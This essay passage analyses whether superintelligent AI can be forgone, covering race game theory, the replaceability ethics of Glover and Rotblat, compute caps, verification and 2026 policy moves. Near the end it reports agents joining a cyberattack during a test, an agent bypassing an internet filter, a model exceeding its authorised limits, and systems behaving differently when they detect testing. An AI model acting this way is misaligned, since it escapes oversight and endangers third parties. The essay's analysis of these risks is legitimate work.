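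The usual objection is that nobody can foresee which technologies will be protective. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate for long. Even a purely defensive technology can be dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, partly because such defences would have given each side a reason to build more missiles.

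Sandbrink et al. accept that their policy requires people to foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and claim only that both are "sometimes viable". That may be enough, because foresight doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose advancing the right technology lowers a risk by 5 percentage points and advancing the wrong one raises it by 5. Funders who choose correctly 60 per cent of the time lower the risk by 1 point on average. But if a wrong choice raises the risk by 8 points, the same funders make things slightly worse. The policy is therefore most promising for technologies with few other uses, such as coded locks or instruments that detect nuclear tests, which are hard to turn into weapons. A general advance in biology, by contrast, could help both vaccine makers and terrorists.

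### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People who work on a dangerous technology often defend themselves by saying that somebody else would take their place. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another candidate would otherwise take the job. Glover judges actions by their consequences, and he thinks this argument is hard to answer for anyone who does so, even though the same argument would excuse a hired killer.

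People sometimes think they make no difference when they actually make a small one. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. But the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

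Bringing a technology forward can work the same way. If a hundred equally important teams bring it forward by ten years, each team's share is about five weeks. Even five weeks can matter. In the earlier example, the first five weeks of delay lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points, which saves about 5 million lives on average.

The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits if a replacement would do exactly the same work, but replacements are seldom perfect. Drago notes that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another 500 million before he accepted. A company would not pay that much for someone it could easily replace.

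Glover himself replies that a refusal has other effects. The scientist could do something more useful instead, which the person who takes the job might not have done. Colleagues may think less of weapons research if someone they respect turns it down, and a person who has refused can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, just as each person who loses confidence in a currency gives others a reason to sell it. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

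### Rotblat's departure

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had no bomb. His case shows how far a person's effect on the outcome can differ from their part in it. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he wrote that he had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He had never imagined that the Allies would use theirs. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as later saying that he became very unhappy with the work but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. That fear ended late in 1944, and he left before Christmas.

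His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the United States tested seven months later. It could hardly have influenced his colleagues either. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash conferences, he was not allowed to tell them why he was leaving, and security officers compiled a thick file that accused him of spying. He first published his reasons more than forty years later, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons through Pugwash, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. But he might have campaigned even if he had stayed, since other veterans of the project also did.

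If only consequences matter, leaving was therefore not much better than staying. Many people would still say that Rotblat was right, because he stopped taking part in something he could no longer justify. Glover calls this idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may dominate the world, but not through him. Glover is suspicious of it because other people may suffer when one person refuses to do something wrong. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who must either shoot one of twenty captives or let soldiers shoot them all. Glover would admire a traveller who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but would still think he had made the wrong decision.

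Rotblat's case is easier, because nobody seems to have suffered from his leaving. It also shows why being replaceable is a poor defence against a charge of complicity. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that people are complicit in another's wrong only if they contribute causally to it. But a person can contribute without making a difference to the outcome. If a gunman kills someone whom his accomplice would otherwise have shot, the gunman is still the killer. Similarly, a physicist's calculations help produce a bomb even if a colleague would have done them a week later.

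A group can sometimes change what one person can't. *The Difference We Make* (Forcehimes and Semrau, 2015) describes this problem with carbon emissions, where joint cuts would do a lot of good but a person who acts alone makes a sacrifice that does no good. Los Alamos could easily spare one physicist but would have struggled if two hundred had left. The secrecy around Rotblat's reasons for leaving made it harder for his colleagues even to discuss leaving together.

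### Does talk of a race create one?

People are less likely to organise a refusal if they think it is hopeless. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of describing AI development as a race separately from the risks of an actual race. They worry, for example, that developers will cut corners. In the game with two rivals, talk of a race raises *p*, the probability each state assigns to its rival building the technology.

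Such talk is self-fulfilling in the earlier example where owning the technology alone is a burden but facing an armed rival without it is worse (*a* = −2, *l* = 10 and *c* = 4). Both states build if they are suspicious enough of each other, so a few influential people can help start a race by announcing one. In the prisoner's dilemma such talk makes no difference, because both states build anyway.

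Drago makes a similar charge against Mechanize, which needs to recruit scarce engineers and so has a reason to tell them that its path is inevitable. He adds that people who believed this wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about, and compares Mechanize to Marx, who predicted a revolution and also wrote a pamphlet to start one. That comparison is unfair, because someone who thinks an event is inevitable can still want it to come sooner. Marx himself wrote that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can shorten and lessen the birth pangs. But if people can choose to speed up an inevitable event, they can also choose to slow it down.

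Keeping quiet about a real race is also dangerous. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. The expert papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treat competition between the United States and China as a serious strategic problem.

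The same game gives a rough idea of how much each mistake lowers a state's score. Suppose the true chance that the rival will build is 90 per cent, but a state thinks it is only 10 per cent and abstains. It scores −9 on average, when building would have scored −3.8. If the true chance is 10 per cent and the state thinks it is 90 per cent, it builds and scores −2.2 instead of −1, or −4 if its programme leads the rival to build as well. Underestimating the chance therefore loses the state 5.2 points on average, and overestimating it loses between 1.2 and 3. With these payoffs underestimating is the worse mistake, which helps explain why governments tend to assume the worst about each other. But both mistakes lose enough points to make accurate intelligence about the rival very valuable.

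Joining a race to build superintelligent AI may not make a state safe, even if its reasons for joining are correct. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing also make the race extremely dangerous. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has a strong reason to attack the leader before it finishes.

### Could humanity get better at refusing?

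So far this section has assumed that humanity will always fail to forgo a decisive technology. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that humanity could become better at acting together. He concedes that it is not well coordinated today, but he thinks a civilisation that could act on shared intentions would be able to choose which technologies to develop. He cites *The Choice Transition*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas. It suggests that farsighted, deliberate steering could one day shape the future more than blind forces such as evolution do, and that the influence of such steering might become permanent once it was large enough.

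The ban with a 2 per cent yearly chance of failing is certain to fail eventually if that chance stays the same. But if better institutions make the chance a twentieth lower each year than the year before, the ban has a 67 per cent chance of never failing. If they make it only a hundredth lower each year, the ban has a 13 per cent chance of never failing. A delay can therefore become permanent if humanity's ability to enforce the ban improves fast enough.

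The yearly chance that a ban fails could also rise, because a banned technology usually becomes cheaper and easier to hide as science advances. If that chance starts at 2 per cent and rises by a twentieth each year, the ban has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. A ban's prospects depend on whether institutions improve faster than the technology becomes easier to build.

History gives mixed evidence on whether governments are getting better at controlling dangerous technologies. In 1945 there were no international inspections of nuclear plants, and now almost every state without nuclear weapons has agreed to them. Governments have also nearly eliminated CFCs. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons has expired, and the ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors after fifty years. Kulveit is right that past failures don't prove humanity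 will always fail, but these cases don't show steady improvement either. His objection does give governments a reason to support a ban they expect to fail, if they would use the time to build institutions that could make the next ban last.

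## Could advanced AI be forgone?

Barnett and colleagues revived the argument because of AI, which they treat as one technology, but for anyone who hopes to refuse it, AI is at least two. Early versions of the agents that Mechanize hopes will take over entire jobs are already on sale and improve a little with every release, so there is no obvious point at which to refuse them. Superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, does not exist yet, and humanity could still choose not to build it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable people at most mental tasks, lies between the two, and a few researchers think it has already arrived.

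### How large and how quick is the advantage?

Barnett and colleagues expect a nation without AI to fall far behind, but how far depends on how much faster other nations would grow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts that range from a few per cent of extra output over a decade to explosive growth. The low forecasts come mostly from economists, who look at what recent models can do and how slowly firms adopt them. The high forecasts assume that AGI arrives and then improves itself.

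Suppose two economies start out the same size and one grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. If AI lets the other grow by 3 per cent, it will be 10 per cent larger after ten years, which is useful but hardly decisive. If AI lets it grow by 30 per cent, it will be eleven times as large.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which forecast is right. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length of time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. If AI increasingly does the work of improving AI, explosive growth becomes more plausible.

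But more code doesn't always mean more useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no comparable rise in downloads. Sceptics expect similar delays elsewhere because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

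Katzke and Futerman think AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if two conditions were met. AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles before they could fire. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether AI could provide such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead.

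The clearest evidence of what AI could do as a weapon comes from computer networks. According to an investigation METR carried out in August 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face the month before, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The attack is alarming, but it falls far short of disarming a nuclear power.

As with the hydrogen bomb, a government may race for an advantage that doesn't exist. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, but a company's plans don't show what its government intends.

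### Would a more limited AI be enough?

According to Barnett and colleagues, AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Their example is cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. Simple arithmetic supports their claim, because needing a person limits output in a way that full automation does not. If machines do 90 per cent of a job and a person must do the rest, that person can get through at most ten times as much work, however fast the machines become.

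Still, a tenfold increase would transform most economies. A firm also gains little by removing someone who catches expensive mistakes until the machine can catch them equally well. Barnett and colleagues are probably right about routine work in the long run, but their argument is about whether AI that replaces workers would outcompete AI that assists them in a market where both are legal. It doesn't show that a country limited to AI that assists workers would lose its position.

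Drago expects workers to pay for tools that help them compete with automated rivals, but only for a limited time, because people who have lost their incomes can buy little. He also argues that people's choices brought AI forward by decades. Google published the design behind today's language models, donors funded OpenAI when it began as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Barnett and colleagues, however, estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years after enough computing power became available. If they are right, these choices probably brought AI forward by years rather than decades.

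In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) proposes capping the computation that anyone may use to train or run an AI system at around the level of the best systems of that time. He thinks people could still get nearly all the benefits they really want. GPT-4 and its contemporaries had many unexplored uses, and some of the most valuable systems are narrow and small. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Companies have since trained many models beyond Aguirre's proposed cap, so a similar cap would now have to be higher or take away systems that people already use.

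Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed a different kind of limit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world but have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would estimate their uncertainty. Scientists could use the system for research, or to judge whether an AI agent's next action was dangerous.

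But a system without goals may be easy to turn into an agent. Aguirre notes that programmers can already make a language model act as an agent by wrapping it in other software. The owner of a very capable Scientist AI could ask which action would best achieve some aim, carry it out, and ask again. A ban on agents would therefore have to control how people use such systems as well as how developers build them.

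Limited AI looks like a good substitute for superintelligence if every country accepts the limit. It could help develop medicines and raise incomes, and no country would need superintelligence to defend itself against another country's. If one state accepts the limit and its rival does not, limited AI might be worth very little to the state that accepted it. The case for limited AI is therefore much stronger as part of an agreement than as one country's policy.

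### What if it harms its owner?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that advanced AI would give its owner much of an advantage. In Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argues that an AI likely to destroy its maker is no more worth building than a useless machine. Almost nobody eats sand, she points out, because almost nobody would gain from it. People likewise don't need a treaty to avoid building useless machines.

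Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions. The first danger is that a rival will attack the leading project. Rivals would understand what was at stake, since otherwise they would not be racing. If a state tried to hide its project, others would probably notice the electricity, buildings and supplies. If rivals held back because they expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

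The same assumptions make it harder to keep control of the system. A decisive lead requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American project to protect democracy from China could end democracy in America.

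Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the danger of war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. But either country might take that risk if it could see the other's AI improving explosively.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their conclusion with a game in which each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. By the reasoning of the earlier game, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. This threshold depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score were 9, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and if it were 11, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did.

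Grace's model helps explain where such scores might come from. Two players each own property worth 10, and building AI costs 1. If either player builds it, there is some chance, which Grace sets at 50 per cent, that both lose everything. If they survive and only one has built AI, the builder takes the other's property. The table adds other values, including cases in which destruction counts as a loss of 100 because extinction is worse than losing to a rival.

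| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Loss if destroyed | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | Always build |
| 50% | 10 | Build if the rival is more than 20% likely to |
| 15% | 100 | Build if the rival is more than 50% likely to |
| 95% | 10 | Never build |

Two people can therefore agree on a 15 per cent risk and still disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma, if one thinks extinction is about as bad as defeat and the other thinks it is ten times worse.

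*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller model to answer critics who say a moratorium on superintelligence would go against states' interests. Each of two states either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. In one version, racing against an equal that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

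When the states are equal and the winner takes everything (W = 1), the formulas imply that a state should race regardless of what its rival does if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, is below 1.6. It should always pause if C is above 8.9, and match its rival if C is in between. If the loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7), the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. In both cases, a state that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good should join a pause but not begin one alone.

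Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that a moderate lead can be worse than near parity, although they say that racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level. If the leader would win 80 per cent of the time when both pause, it would join a pause for almost any positive C. But the other state would keep racing unless C exceeded 3.1, because cutting corners would be its only good chance of catching up.

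In this model, somebody always builds superintelligence, and a pause only makes the winner safer. Even if the model is right, it supports delaying superintelligence rather than forgoing it. It also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which may make pausing look better than it is. Two of the seven researchers, including Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

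They also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded. That evidence is one-sided, since President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The best reply for racing comes from Katzke and Futerman's own paper. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. The United States will go ahead, even though it knows that doing so may kill everyone. But it would stop if inspections or an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10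 per cent.

Builders may also underestimate the danger. If six companies could build a superintelligence and each independently had a one-in-five chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would do so is 74 per cent. A founder might also build it knowing the risk, because success would bring fame and money while most of the harm from failure would fall on other people. Grace's comparison with sand works only if nearly everyone able to build the technology recognises the danger and shares it.

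Some of the friends Grace asked said that even a small chance of survival made it worth racing, because the winner's values would shape the whole future. She answers with a model in which an unsafe AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival spends all its effort on speed. Investing fully in safety would cut the other player's chance of being first from 50 per cent to zero. It is still that player's best choice, because half of the safety work also protects the rival's system, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than winning. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a rival's racing is a reason to join.

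### Who could build it, and who would notice?

For now, few organisations can train the most capable models, because training requires enormous numbers of specialised chips. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply.

Competitors have often caught up quickly once one developer showed what was possible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Theft could be even faster, because a trained model is a file. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any company could reliably keep that file from a determined foreign intelligence service.

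Inspectors could enforce a limit more easily on large training runs than on small ones. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. A run on the scale of GPT-4's, about 10²⁵ operations, would need roughly 3,200 chips for three months. That many would fit in an ordinary-looking building. A run a hundred times larger would need 320,000 chips and as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes, which would be hard to hide.

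However, Aguirre expects better algorithms and data to produce considerably more capable systems with the same computation. He argues that this is one reason people would lose little under a cap, but it also means that a fixed cap would gradually stop working. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, the run with 320,000 chips would need only 10,000 after five years. A pause might slow this progress by sending money and researchers elsewhere, but governments would probably still have to lower the cap from time to time.

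*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually check large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways. These include security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. Engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of this equipment. Equipment that could confirm how much computation a data centre had used, without revealing its purpose, would avoid some of the dangers that make states refuse inspections.

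A superintelligence project probably wouldn't be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Aguirre sees no clear line between general-purpose AI and superintelligence, and companies that sell chatbots are also trying to build AGI with the same kinds of chips and many of the same methods. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would find it much harder to tell what a new model could do. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

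### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear bomb material, because only a few companies can make the best chips, whereas at least 31 countries have had a plant that could make some bomb material. But bomb material has few other uses, while ordinary businesses already use millions of AI chips.

Copying an AI model takes almost no resources, whereas each additional nuclear bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. A state that steals one model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Inspectors who arrive after a model has spread may therefore be too late, which makes it more important to stop development early.

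Other countries could detect a hydrogen bomb test from abroad, but developers can test an AI model inside a data centre. The results may mislead even the developers. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

A government pays for a nuclear programme for years before it has a weapon, whereas an AI company can sell each improved model and use the income to develop the next one. That gives investors a reason to continue even if no government wants a race.

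The strongest reason to think that superintelligence might be easier to forgo than the atomic bomb is that superintelligence could endanger its owner. An atomic bomb doesn't choose its own target, so the United States could own one in 1945 without risking that it would take over the country. If governments came to believe that superintelligence carried that risk, they would have a reason to refuse it that they never had with nuclear weapons.

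### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus abandoned a commitment to delay for the reason we would expect from the game.

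OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run of that kind until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, one of its agents got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI then halted all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

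These pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons without waiting for its rivals. They were clearly delays, since OpenAI intended to continue. Its decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), was restraint in use, because the model already existed. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

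In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The launch was consistent with the essay, because Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, but it shows how little a call for coordination changes before anyone has agreed to it.

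The agreements that governments and companies made went no further. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and begin a dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks could make each side less suspicious of the other, but the two governments did not agree to limit what either may build.

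None of these steps commits anyone to forgo superintelligence. Even the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for in October 2025 would end once scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Aguirre comes closer to proposing that humanity forgo it. He wants an indefinite limit, and his answer to whether anyone should build superhuman AI is "Not now, perhaps not ever."
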